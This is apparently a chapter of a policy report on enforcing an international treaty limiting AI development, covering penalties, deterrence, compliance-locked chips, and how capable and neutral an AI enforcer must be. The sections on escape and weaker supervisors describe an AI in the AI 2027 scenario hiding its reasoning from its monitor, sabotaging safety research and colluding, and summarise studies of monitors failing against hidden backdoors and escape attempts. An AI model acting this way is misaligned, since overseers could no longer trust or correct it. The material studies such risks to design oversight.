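Erasing the inspector's memory also means that nobody can go back and examine how it reached its answer. The accused party could keep the original files under seal, and the system could keep a signed record of the model, the question and the digital fingerprints of those files. The panel could then repeat the inspection with the same material, or test the answer with a different model. To find an error that the model made every time, the panel would have to check the records by another method, such as adding up the FLOP with ordinary software.

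## What follows a finding of violation

Suppose a review panel confirms that a party carried out a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the example treaty's limit. The finding has no effect unless someone stops the party or penalizes it for the run. The available measures differ in how many people must cooperate and how much harm they do if the finding is wrong.

### The ladder of consequences

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) lists ways to enforce an AI treaty, starting with extra inspections, then sanctions, visa bans and asset freezes, and, as a last resort, destroying AI infrastructure. The table adds intermediate steps. No AI treaty has tested any of these measures, so the speeds are rough estimates based partly on older agreements.

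| Measure | Who must act | How fast it works | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for explanation | The enforcer asks and the party answers | Days | Yes |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors, with the host's cooperation | Days to weeks | Mostly, though inspectors remember what they saw |
| Loss of treaty benefits | The treaty's governing body, unless the loss is automatic | Immediately to years | Yes |
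| Disabling of chips | Whoever holds the digital keys or can cut the power | Seconds to days | Yes for a pause, no if someone destroys the chips |
| Sanctions | Governments, banks and companies in many countries | Months to years | Legally yes, but lost trade may not return |
| Force | The armed forces of one or more states, or an armed enforcer | Hours to weeks | No |

A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspicious site at another state's request. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows them, but in its first 25 years no government asked for one.

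A state can lose benefits only if the treaty provides some. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies help their members with peaceful uses of the technology. The chemical weapons agency suspended some of Syria's rights after Syria used chemical weapons, but only in 2021, four years after the attacks in question. For an AI treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest giving members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Losing that access would worry a small country much more than the United States or China, which have their own infrastructure.

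Sanctions are slow because each government has to apply them through its own laws. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, the first UN sanctions followed in 2006, and Iran accepted detailed limits only in 2015. A party that needed a few months to finish a forbidden training run could do so well before sanctions took effect.

Force is faster, but it can also end the monitoring. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the level needed for a bomb. Inspectors have had no access to key sites since the strikes, and the fate of the stockpile remains uncertain, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*.

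### When cheating does not pay

A state that is thinking about cheating has to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss. Let p be its chance of getting caught, L its loss if caught and G its gain if not. Cheating does not pay when

p × L > (1 − p) × G

In Avenhaus's simplest inspection game, a penalty deters a violation only if p × L exceeds (1 − p) × G, where p is the probability of detection, L is the loss the penalty imposes, and G is the gain from an undetected violation. If p is 30% and G is 100, then 0.3 × L must exceed 70, so L must exceed about 233. With the same G, if the treaty cannot impose a loss greater than 100, p must exceed 50%.

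For this calculation, a state counts as caught only if it suffers the penalty. Suppose the enforcer detects 80% of violations but governments impose the penalty only half the time. The effective p is then 40%, and L must exceed 150 to deter a gain of 100. If governments always imposed the penalty after detection, L would have to exceed only 25, one-sixth as much.

Punishing innocent states weakens deterrence. If a compliant state has a probability q of suffering the same penalty, cheating adds only p − q to its risk, and the condition becomes

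(p − q) × L > (1 − p) × G

With p at 30%, G at 100 and q at 5%, the L needed rises from 233 to 280. A state may also stop complying if compliance does not protect it, as Iran did. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was in compliance. As the sanctions intensified, Iran began to break the deal's limits.

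The condition is hardest to satisfy when G is enormous. A state that expected superintelligence to give it lasting military dominance might accept almost any penalty, especially if it expected to become strong enough to withstand it.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) agree that no realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to a state's survival, but they doubt that a treaty on superintelligence would need strong enforcement. They argue that a race could lead to war, loss of control of the AI or the collapse of democratic government, so a well-informed state would race only because it feared its rival would.

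They call this a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their explanation.) With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Monitoring could then be far from perfect and still be enough.

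The argument depends on what leaders believe about the danger. In another example, the United States races because it thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. A treaty that cut the chance of China building one to below 10% would change that decision even if it imposed no penalty. But a treaty most needs to deter governments that are confident they could control their own systems, and those governments would still see a large gain in cheating.

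### Why automatic penalties are more credible

Punishing a great power also hurts the states that punish it. A government that stops trading with China loses exports, and if China has already finished its forbidden training run, sanctions will not undo it. The government may then prefer not to impose them. If China expects this, the threat of sanctions will not deter it.

Under an automatic penalty, governments accept the consequences in advance and cannot reconsider after a violation. Powerful states are hard to persuade to agree to a penalty they could not block.

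### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining. It would license and inspect the rest. Violators would face swift and certain punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would give up its own bombs, but only after the system of control was working.

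A few days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones, and the veto would stay. In December the commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go further without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The two governments disagreed about more than the veto. Most members of the United Nations were then closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union, so Soviet leaders had reason to expect to lose a majority vote. The plan would also have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while only the United States had atomic bombs. Stalin already had a bomb programme under way, so he might have rejected any plan that stopped it.

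Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind an earlier version of the plan, thought the punishment clause was a mistake. He believed it added nothing to the treaty, because only the United States could have punished the Soviet Union, and that would have meant war. He also thought Moscow would see the clause as an attempt to turn the United Nations into an alliance against the Soviet Union.

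A neutral AI enforcer could ease states' fear of a hostile majority, because its findings would not depend on a vote. It would not settle who disarms first, and Acheson's objection would remain unless the enforcer could impose a serious penalty on a great power without a war.

### The Iran snapback

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The parties also agreed on a procedure called snapback, which could restore UN sanctions and which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* describes how any participant could start a 30-day period by notifying the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions returned at the end of that period unless the Council voted to continue the relief.

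This reversed the effect of the veto. Normally Russia or China could block new sanctions on Iran. Under snapback, the Council had to pass a resolution to keep sanctions away, and Britain, France or the United States could veto it. Events in 2025 went as follows:

1. On 28 August, Britain, France and Germany notified the Council that Iran had broken the deal.
2. On 19 September, the Council voted on a resolution to continue the relief. It received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, so it failed without a veto.
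3. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension of the deal. It failed by the same margin.
4. At 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September, the sanctions returned.

Russia and China deny that the last step had any legal effect. After the second vote, the Russian ambassador said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." The two countries argue that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and so lost the right to use its procedures. Russia also said that the three governments had skipped the deal's process for settling disputes, UN News (2025) reported.

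Britain replied that the rules required only a notification from a participant that believed Iran was in serious breach. Russia and China hold that all the old sanctions ended for good when the Council's 2015 resolution expired on 18 October 2025.

The dispute has weakened the sanctions. In September 2026, Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reported that the UN committee meant to oversee the sanctions had not met in the year since the Security Council re-established it. Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts that would have investigated breaches. On 17 September they vetoed the panel's renewal (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026).

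Britain says the sanctions on Iran still bind every state. The United States accuses Russia of sending Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, and plans to set up a monitoring panel outside the Council, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

Snapback made the decision to restore sanctions automatic, but governments still had to enforce them. An AI judge's penalties would also depend on governments to carry them out. A neutral judge might remove the complaint that the accusers were themselves violators, but the accused could still argue that the judge had not followed the agreed procedure.

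The precedent is also limited because Russia and China accepted in 2015 only that they could not veto the return of sanctions on another country, Iran. Under an AI treaty, the United States and China would have to accept punishment of themselves, as Baruch had asked the Soviet Union to do.

### Hardware that blocks forbidden use

Compliance-locked hardware consists of chips, or devices attached to them, that block computing the treaty forbids. Unlike a penalty, which deters cheating by increasing the loss from it, the hardware reduces the gain, because the state cannot finish the forbidden run.

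In one possible design, each chip runs at full speed only while it holds a digital licence, which the treaty's authority renews every month. If a party violates the treaty, the authority stops renewing its licences, and the chips slow down or stop. The party cannot avoid this by disconnecting the chips, because they would then receive no new licences.

Another design limits the speed of communication between groups of chips. In Scher's example, groups of 64 chips train a model together. Each group processes different data, and after every step the groups exchange updates to the model's weights. A slow connection makes this training impractical, but each group can still answer users' questions, which requires little communication.

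If the model has 100 billion weights and each update takes two bytes per weight, a full update is 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes. Over 100,000 training steps, the delays would add up to about five years. The same connection could carry tens of thousands of short written answers every second.

Better training methods could defeat this limit. If a developer needed to exchange updates only once every 500 steps, the delay would fall below four days. Like the FLOP limits, this one would have to tighten as methods improved.

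Security is a more basic problem. A state that wants to cheat has the chips in its own buildings and can spend years trying to break the locks, and current chips might not withstand those attempts. In the example treaty, inspectors therefore start with ongoing physical access to the chips while engineers develop tamper-resistant hardware. Locks also can't prevent a state from using smuggled chips that never had them.

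A working lock would be dangerous, because anyone who stole the authority's signing key might be able to shut down a country's data centres. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with monitoring tools that can also enforce, for example by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. But if the accused party had to be one of them, it would regain its veto over enforcement.

### The case against automatic penalties

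When violations are rare, most alarms can be false. Even if a penalty requires 90% confidence that a state broke the agreement, up to one penalty in ten could fall on an innocent state. That error rate may be tolerable when the penalty is a pause with compensation, but not when it is an air strike. An automatic system also can't hesitate over an odd-looking case, as a council can, unless its designers anticipated that kind of doubt.

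Automatic penalties could also escalate a crisis. If a country's data centres suddenly stopped, its leaders might not know whether they were facing a treaty penalty or the start of an attack, especially if the armed forces used the same chips. And if the response moved up the ladder one step every five days while a party refused to comply, it would go from a request for explanation to the use of force in 25 days, without any government having decided to start a war.

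An automatic penalty may leave diplomats without enough time to negotiate or anything to offer. The European governments and Iran did not reach an agreement in the 30 days before snapback. The governments offered to extend the deal if Iran cooperated with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to negotiations. Iran proposed a delay of several months in return for steps on its nuclear programme, according to Axios' *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran* (2025).

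The deadline may have helped at first, since Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA on inspections 12 days after the process began. But Iran moved to suspend that agreement when the sanctions returned, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The European governments also could not wait long, because their right to use snapback expired on 18 October.

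### Delays that grow with the severity of the measure

A compromise is to make penalties automatic but delay the more severe ones, so that people have time to find mistakes and negotiate. For the suspected 10²⁵ FLOP run, the treaty could set a schedule like this:

- **Immediately:** the enforcer asks for an explanation and pauses large training jobs at the suspected data centre.
- **Within 3 days:** inspectors visit the site. If they find nothing, the pause ends and the party receives compensation.
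- **14 days after a finding:** the party loses treaty benefits.
- **30 days after a finding:** sanctions begin.
- **90 days after a finding:** inspectors permanently disable the chips used in the violation.
- **Force:** never automatic. Governments have to decide.

The numbers are only illustrative, but the early pause is essential. Without it, the delays would give a cheating party time to finish. If a party needed 60 days to complete a dangerous model, sanctions that began after 30 days and took a year to hurt its economy would come too late. A five-day pause would cost $24 million, a sixth of the $144 million estimated earlier for a month's closure, which is small compared with the harm from missing a real violation.

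The treaty also has to specify who can cancel a penalty during the delay. Suppose the example treaty copied snapback and required its Executive Council to be unanimous to cancel a penalty, rather than to confirm a violation. The accused founder could no longer block a penalty with its own vote, but its rival could keep an unjust penalty in force. A vote by members other than the accused and its accuser would avoid both problems, as long as the two great powers trusted those members to be impartial.

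A great power could still ignore every measure short of force. If it broke the locks on its chips and could withstand sanctions, the other governments would have to choose between accepting the violation and risking a war, unless they had given the enforcer enough power to stop the training run.

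## How capable the enforcer must be

A more capable enforcer could be one with the power to stop a training run, greater intelligence (better reasoning and problem-solving), or more access to evidence.

Monitoring depends mostly on access. With reliable meters in every data centre, ordinary software could add up the operations and compare them with the example treaty's limit. If a party hid a data centre, even a highly intelligent enforcer would have no readings from it to add up. Judging takes more intelligence, particularly when the treaty uses a vague phrase such as "materially advance" or the accused party submits a thousand pages of technical argument. Enforcing depends on having force, or on states willing to use theirs.

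### When evidence matters more than intelligence

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested how much a monitor can learn from a single record. An AI assistant serves several customers, and one of them asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address. The monitor has to decide whether the answer came from another customer's file. If the wrong address looks as plausible as the right one, no monitor can tell from the answer alone, however intelligent it is. The general limit is

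accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

Accuracy here is the average of the share of leaks that the monitor catches and the share of clean answers that it approves. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the records of leaks differ from those of clean answers, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they never overlap. The best possible accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin toss, when TV is 0, and 70% when TV is 0.4.

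Xu's nine language models also did badly when the evidence was plain. Even when the assistant gave a blood group as a delivery address, they averaged only 61%, while a 20-line program scored 100%. Their average accuracy rose to 90% when they had a second run of the same request, made after the other customers' data was changed, and a rule for comparing the two answers. When Xu told them to imagine the second run instead, they stayed at 50%. More capable models were not detectably better monitors, though a sample of nine could reveal only a large difference.

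In a treaty, repeating a declared job on trusted computers would serve as the second run. If allowed and forbidden jobs produce identical power logs, the parties would gain more by permitting the repeat than by building a more capable enforcer. They would still have to decide what to compare. When Xu's monitors compared only the detail the customer had requested, they caught 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. Comparing the whole answer caught 90% of those leaks but also flagged 76% of clean answers.

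### Why a weaker enforcer might be enough

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Today's computers cannot find the two prime factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number, but a phone given the factors can instantly confirm them by multiplying.

An enforcer could use this difference by making the parties do the hard work. Suppose a party hides parts of a forbidden run in 100 of its 10,000 declared jobs. If the enforcer repeats 300 random jobs, it has a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 100. A more intelligent party could not reduce that chance unless it could predict which jobs would be chosen, but it might find a way to make a forbidden job pass the test.

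*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies a similar idea to a person who reviews a language model's answer. The person accepts the answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance were one half and the checks were independent, a false claim would pass 20 checks about once in a million times. But the claim has to break down into parts that a weaker checker can test, which is possible for a count of operations but much harder for the claim that a research project does not materially advance toward superintelligence.

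Tracking chips from the factory also suits a weaker enforcer. Scher and Thiergart estimate that there are fewer than 20 factories to watch, whereas a data centre can be inconspicuous. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. At the chip speed assumed earlier, such a cluster could reach the example treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. A state could probably hide the building, but it would first have to get 5,000 chips past the count at the factories, and keeping that count requires cameras and honest bookkeeping more than intelligence.

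The enforcer can deter cheating without catching every violation, as long as punishment is likely enough that parties expect to lose more than they gain by cheating.

Some supporters of an armed enforcer think that a billion AI systems of human ability might be enough, without superhuman intelligence, if the systems were thoroughly trustworthy and the alternatives to a deal were dire. A billion systems could read every log and watch every camera, but they would help less with a problem that none of them could understand. If they were all copies of one model, the same trick might fool them all.

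### How a stronger system could escape

A system more capable than the enforcer could disguise forbidden work as something ordinary and win the argument if the enforcer objected. *AI 2027* imagines both in a story where an American company uses an AI system called Agent-3 to monitor its successor, Agent-4. Agent-4 reasons in an internal form that Agent-3 cannot read, and it can predict which results will look good to Agent-3. When humans ask about its research, it gives needlessly confusing explanations.

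Agent-3, the weaker monitor, still finds warning signs. One is that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when random noise disrupts its workings, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the research. But the evidence is circumstantial, a Chinese rival is two months behind, and the committee in charge votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. A treaty enforcer that needed 90% confidence before it issued a finding could likewise notice a problem but be unable to prove it.

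Scher and Thiergart also expect advanced AI to make cheating possible on a larger scale. They cite a security study whose most dangerous category of attacker is a state operation with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. Once AI systems match human experts, a similar operation might use 100,000 such systems. Still more capable systems might break the encryption that protects the enforcer's records, or find a way to make advanced chips outside the monitored factories. AI could also strengthen the checks, but hardware already installed by inspectors is slow to replace. Scher and Thiergart think that trying to design checks now that would withstand superintelligence is probably futile.

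### Experiments with weaker supervisors

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how a supervisor's chance of success depends on the gap in ability between it and the system it supervises. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat the other's supervision, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. A player rated 400 points above its opponent should win ten games for every one it loses. They measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

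They then used the results to predict how well a chain of supervisors would work, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. The table gives the estimated success rate of the best chain when the final system is 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability.

| Game | The supervisor's task | Estimated success | Who gains more from extra intelligence |
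|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group discussion | 13.5% | The supervisor |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | The supervisor |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% | The system under supervision |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% | The supervisor |

Debate looks the most promising of the games, but a judge would be right 50% of the time by guessing. In the code game, stronger models did better mainly because more of their hidden flaws worked. The flaws that worked were no harder to spot. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that favour the supervisor from the start, and where extra intelligence helps the supervisor more than the system being supervised. Counting chips probably meets the first condition better than judging research does. The games are much simpler than real supervision,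 and the percentages are extrapolations from fitted lines.

A weak judge can do better with a strong critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked weaker models to judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. In the most unequal pairing, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of the logic puzzles and the judge only 12.5%. A critic as capable as the answering model raised the judge's score by 14 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. Across five pairings, the critic helped in three and made no difference in two. It helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them.

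Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. Rebuttals may be more useful in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), training with an extra rebuttal let a deliberately weakened judge produce nearly the same accuracy as a standard one.

In a treaty dispute, the rival state's AI system could act as the critic. It would often be about as capable as the accused party's system, and its government would want it to find any flaw. The neutral enforcer could then be weaker than both. But the accused party would have to show its records to a system its rival controlled, and the arrangement would fail if the two systems colluded, as they do in *AI 2027*.

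AI judges may also benefit less from a debate than people do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about little-known scientific and technical topics. About half of the human judges began with a mistaken view. Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, which is still modest for a choice between two statements, and reading a single advocate's argument did not help. Among the weaker AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (possibly by chance), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

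The same experiments give some reason to doubt that a billion copies would be much wiser than a few. Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an outnumbered member who was right gave up the correct answer 26% of the time, while one who was wrong adopted it only 18% of the time. Discussion clearly helped only in seven-member panels of mixed models, where accuracy rose from 58% to 64%.

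When nobody is trying to hide anything, a small supervisor can do well. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), five AI supervisors watched 87 recorded runs of office tasks, such as paying refunds. Each supervisor could replace one action before the agent did something irreversible. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model, performed about as well as the best of the others. GPT-6.1 Sol was the worst at preventing failures, though it was among the best at explaining them afterwards. The agents were also small models and made honest mistakes, so the experiment does not show how these supervisors would handle a state that cheats. It does suggest that the parties should choose an enforcer by testing it on the job it will do, not by its general ability.

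These methods have little record of use outside the laboratory. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### How quickly an enforcer would age

If the parties froze the enforcer on the day the treaty took effect, so that nobody could tamper with it, newer AI systems could soon surpass it. One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Globaia, a website that presents trends in AI, gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, task length would double six times in two years, and the newest systems could then handle tasks 64 times as long as the enforcer could. If the enforcer could manage one-hour tasks, the newest systems could manage tasks of 64 hours, or eight working days.

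The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Doubling every six months would give a factor of 16, and doubling every three months would give a factor of 256. A factor of 64 also does not mean that the newer systems are 64 times as intelligent. Concealing a violation might take a party 64 hours of skilled work and still leave a trace that the enforcer could check in a minute.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the frozen enforcer would be about 28 points behind after two years, more than three times the gap of about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The rate could also change again, as it did in April 2024, when growth in the best score accelerated by 90% according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

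An enforcer built on the best model available would also soon fall behind. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder's article on a count Epoch AI published in July 2026, reports that the top model on the index had changed 17 times since February 2024. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

Despite those changes, the United States still leads China, the other likely founder of a treaty. Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. If the doubling time is four months, a seven-month lag amounts to a factor of about 3.4. An enforcer that matched the best Chinese systems could therefore already be well behind the best American ones.

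Making the enforcer easy to inspect might also put it behind from the start. The parties could build it from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and examine. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. That lag would be one doubling.

### Update the enforcer, cap its rivals or control the chips

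Regular updates would keep the enforcer close in capability to the parties' own systems, but the parties would have to trust each new version as much as the first, and trust whoever approved it. Engels and colleagues give a formula for such repeated risks. If each update has a probability p of causing a permanent loss of control, the chance of avoiding such a loss through n updates is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% risk and an update every seven weeks, that chance falls to half after about 69 updates, or nine years. With annual updates it would take 69 years, if the risk per update stayed the same. But the enforcer would be behind by a factor of eight at the end of each year, and each update would be a larger change, which would probably be harder to check.

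The parties could instead cap their own systems, so that the enforcer would become outdated more slowly. Each party could keep an enforcer it had already examined, but it would have to trust that its rival had no secret project above the cap. A limit on computation also becomes less effective over time. A dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite, in addition to the threefold yearly gain from better training methods. Together, these would let a fixed budget achieve nearly four times as much each year, or about 15 times as much after two years.

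The cap and the enforcer would also depend on each other. The enforcer would be strong enough only while the cap held, and one successful secret training run could produce a system it could not supervise. If the parties exempted the enforcer from the cap to give it a margin of safety, they would create the most capable AI system in the world and would have to trust it accordingly.

Controlling chips requires the least intelligence from the enforcer but the most openness from the parties. They would have to admit inspectors to chip factories and account for chips already sold. Inspectors might also need access to fairly small sites, including military ones. Each party would have to trust the people who kept the chip register, since one false entry could hide thousands of chips. Chip controls also cannot undo a completed training run. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training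 it, and some small models run on a laptop.

The example treaty combines a cap with chip monitoring and limits on research, so it would slow most of the trends that make an enforcer obsolete. A modest enforcer that both governments understood might then be good enough for years, but the treaty would have to take effect before either side had a system that the enforcer could not supervise.

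## Who builds and controls the enforcer, and how its neutrality is tested

Two governments can understand how an enforcer works and still disagree about whether it is neutral. Someone has to choose its training data, write its instructions, run its computers and fund it, and each of these jobs gives a party a chance to bias it.

### Where a party could tilt the enforcer

An AI judge would learn partly from example cases with agreed answers. If one government's lawyers wrote 1,200 of 2,000 examples, they could bias the judge without falsifying any, by including many cases in which the kind of project their own country runs is legal. The general text a model first learns language from is even harder to balance, because some countries and languages have produced far more of it than others.

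Instructions can treat both parties identically and still favour one. For example, a rule that treats missing records from military sites as suspicious will mostly affect whichever state does more of its AI research at such sites. Both governments can read the instructions, so this kind of bias is easier to find than bias in the training data, but they would still have to work out what each rule does in practice.

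Whoever writes the tests influences which faults the parties find, and a government that knew the questions in advance could train the system to pass. The parties face all these choices again with each update. If the system were updated every seven weeks, a party would have about 15 chances in two years to introduce a bias. This is one reason it matters who holds the keys to stop or change the enforcer.

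The operator of the computers could run a different model from the approved one, or delay checks on its own country's sites. Signed records would expose a substituted model, but not false data.

The host country controls electricity, network connections and visas. When the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat in 1988, the UN General Assembly moved a session from New York to Geneva to hear him, but a data centre would be much harder to move.

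Money gives a government influence too. The United States stopped paying its dues to UNESCO, about 22% of the organisation's budget, after UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011. A government can also bias an enforcer by paying for more monitoring of its rival. Suppose each state cheats at ten sites, and extra satellites let the enforcer detect nine of the rival's violations but only six of the funder's. The rival would look like the worse offender, even though every finding was correct.

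### Pressure from a host government

*A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, relies on national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" that could stop training runs and even dissolve companies. Declaring regulators independent in a treaty does not make them so, and such independence is unrealistic in China, where regulators answer to the ruling party. A Chinese regulator might follow the treaty at first, then under-report one training run or accept the results of a test in which a model had deliberately performed badly. Small concessions like these could add up until a company was close to building what the treaty forbids.

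Local officials might interfere even if Beijing wanted to comply, because their careers depend partly on growth and investment. During China's air pollution campaign of 2013–2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their industries. This changed only when the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed local authorities. An AI company that brought jobs and prestige to a province could expect similar protection, so an enforcer should not depend on local technicians to maintain its meters.

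China's civil nuclear industry is a more encouraging example. IAEA inspectors work alongside Chinese agencies that sit within Party-led ministries, and by most accounts the arrangement works well. Outside checks and technical competence may therefore partly make up for the agencies' lack of independence. Foreign experts could supply equipment and train local staff, which would also let them see what was happening at the sites.

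These cases come from other industries, so they can only suggest how an AI treaty might fail. A nuclear power station is also less strategically valuable than a system close to superintelligence. An American regulator would face pressure from powerful companies and from a president who wants to preserve the country's lead.

### Four possible builders

| Builder | Nearest precedent | Main advantage | Main weakness |
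|---|---|---|---|
| One state's laboratory | National intelligence agencies that monitor treaties | Access to the most capable models | The rival must trust its opponent's engineers |
| A joint project | The US–Russian commission under New START | Each side can watch every step | Either side can block progress |
| An international body | The IAEA | Permanent staff and support from many states | States compete to control appointments |
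| Third states | The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal | No direct stake in the rivalry | Less technical capacity, and exposure to pressure from great powers |

A leading laboratory could probably build the enforcer fastest, but it would then be checking its own company's compliance. Inspecting the enforcer's weights would not be enough to reassure the laboratory's rival.

If the United States and China built the enforcer together, engineers from both countries could jointly approve its data and instructions, much as the New START commission made decisions by consensus. The engineers would also learn each other's training methods, which could speed up the competition between the two countries if the treaty collapsed. An enforcer that treated both countries fairly might still be unfair to India, which had no part in building it.

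The IAEA shows how states can influence an international body through its appointments. Wasil and colleagues describe a board of 35 states, 13 of which have seats because of their advanced nuclear technology. A new Director General needs two-thirds of the board and the approval of the full membership, then appoints many of the senior staff and oversees the recruitment of inspectors. If every board member votes, 12 can block a candidate, so those 13 states could block one without any others. Sometimes a single state can block appointments, as the United States did at the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body.

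Third countries have helped hostile governments settle disputes before. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which began work in The Hague in 1981, has nine members, three chosen by each government and three from other countries. It has settled thousands of claims, but its neutral members were not safe from pressure. In 1984 two of the Iranian arbitrators physically attacked a Swedish colleague. A small country that built an AI enforcer could also face pressure, because it would probably need American-designed chips and might fear losing trade with China.

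The parties could divide the work, for example by jointly choosing an open-weight model, letting third states run it on computers in two countries, and having an international body test it. Corrupting the enforcer would then take more people, but a fault in the original model would still pass through every stage. The example treaty gives special weight to independent checks by the United States and China, so even a shared enforcer might work beside two national monitoring systems. A more radical alternative is to build one enforcer for each side.

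### What impartiality means for judges and inspectors

International institutions protect impartiality with rules about who may do the job, who pays them and when they must step aside. Under the *Statute of the International Court of Justice* (1945), no two of the Court's 15 judges may come from the same state. Judges may not hold political office or help decide a case they have already worked on. The UN pays the Court's expenses and cannot reduce a judge's salary during the judge's term. Only the other judges can dismiss a judge, and they must be unanimous.

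The same Statute lets judges hear cases that involve their own countries. If only one party has a judge of its nationality on the Court, the other may choose one for that case, and if neither does, both may. This temporary member, called a judge ad hoc, has an equal vote and makes the same promise of impartiality. Ma and Guo (2017), in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, trace the rule to a wish to put the parties on an equal footing. A judge who knows a country's legal system can also make sure colleagues understand its case, even if they then reject it.

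Inspectors and arbitrators follow different rules:

- The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to seek or receive instructions from anyone outside the agency, including their own governments.
- A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can reject a proposed inspector within 30 days of receiving the list of names. It cannot wait until it learns of an inspection and then remove someone from the team. If its refusals leave too few inspectors, the agency's head can take the matter to the member states.
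- The International Bar Association's guidelines tell arbitrators to decline a case if a reasonable, informed outsider would have justifiable doubts about their impartiality. Some conflicts require only disclosure. Others, such as a significant financial interest in one of the parties, disqualify an arbitrator even if both parties consent.

The arbitrators' guidelines do not require proof of actual bias to disqualify an arbitrator, because the losing party has to be able to accept the result. A similar rule for AI would probably exclude an enforcer built solely by one party's leading laboratory, even if it performed well.

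### How often judges support their own state

Despite the Court's formal safeguards, *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005) found strong evidence that its judges favour the states that appoint them. The paper's 2004 draft gives the counts for 56 cases since 1946. Judges voted for their own state 72 times out of 81 when it was the applicant and 71 times out of 79 when it was the respondent, or about 90% in both roles. Judges with no such connection voted for the applicant 48% of the time and for the respondent 47%.

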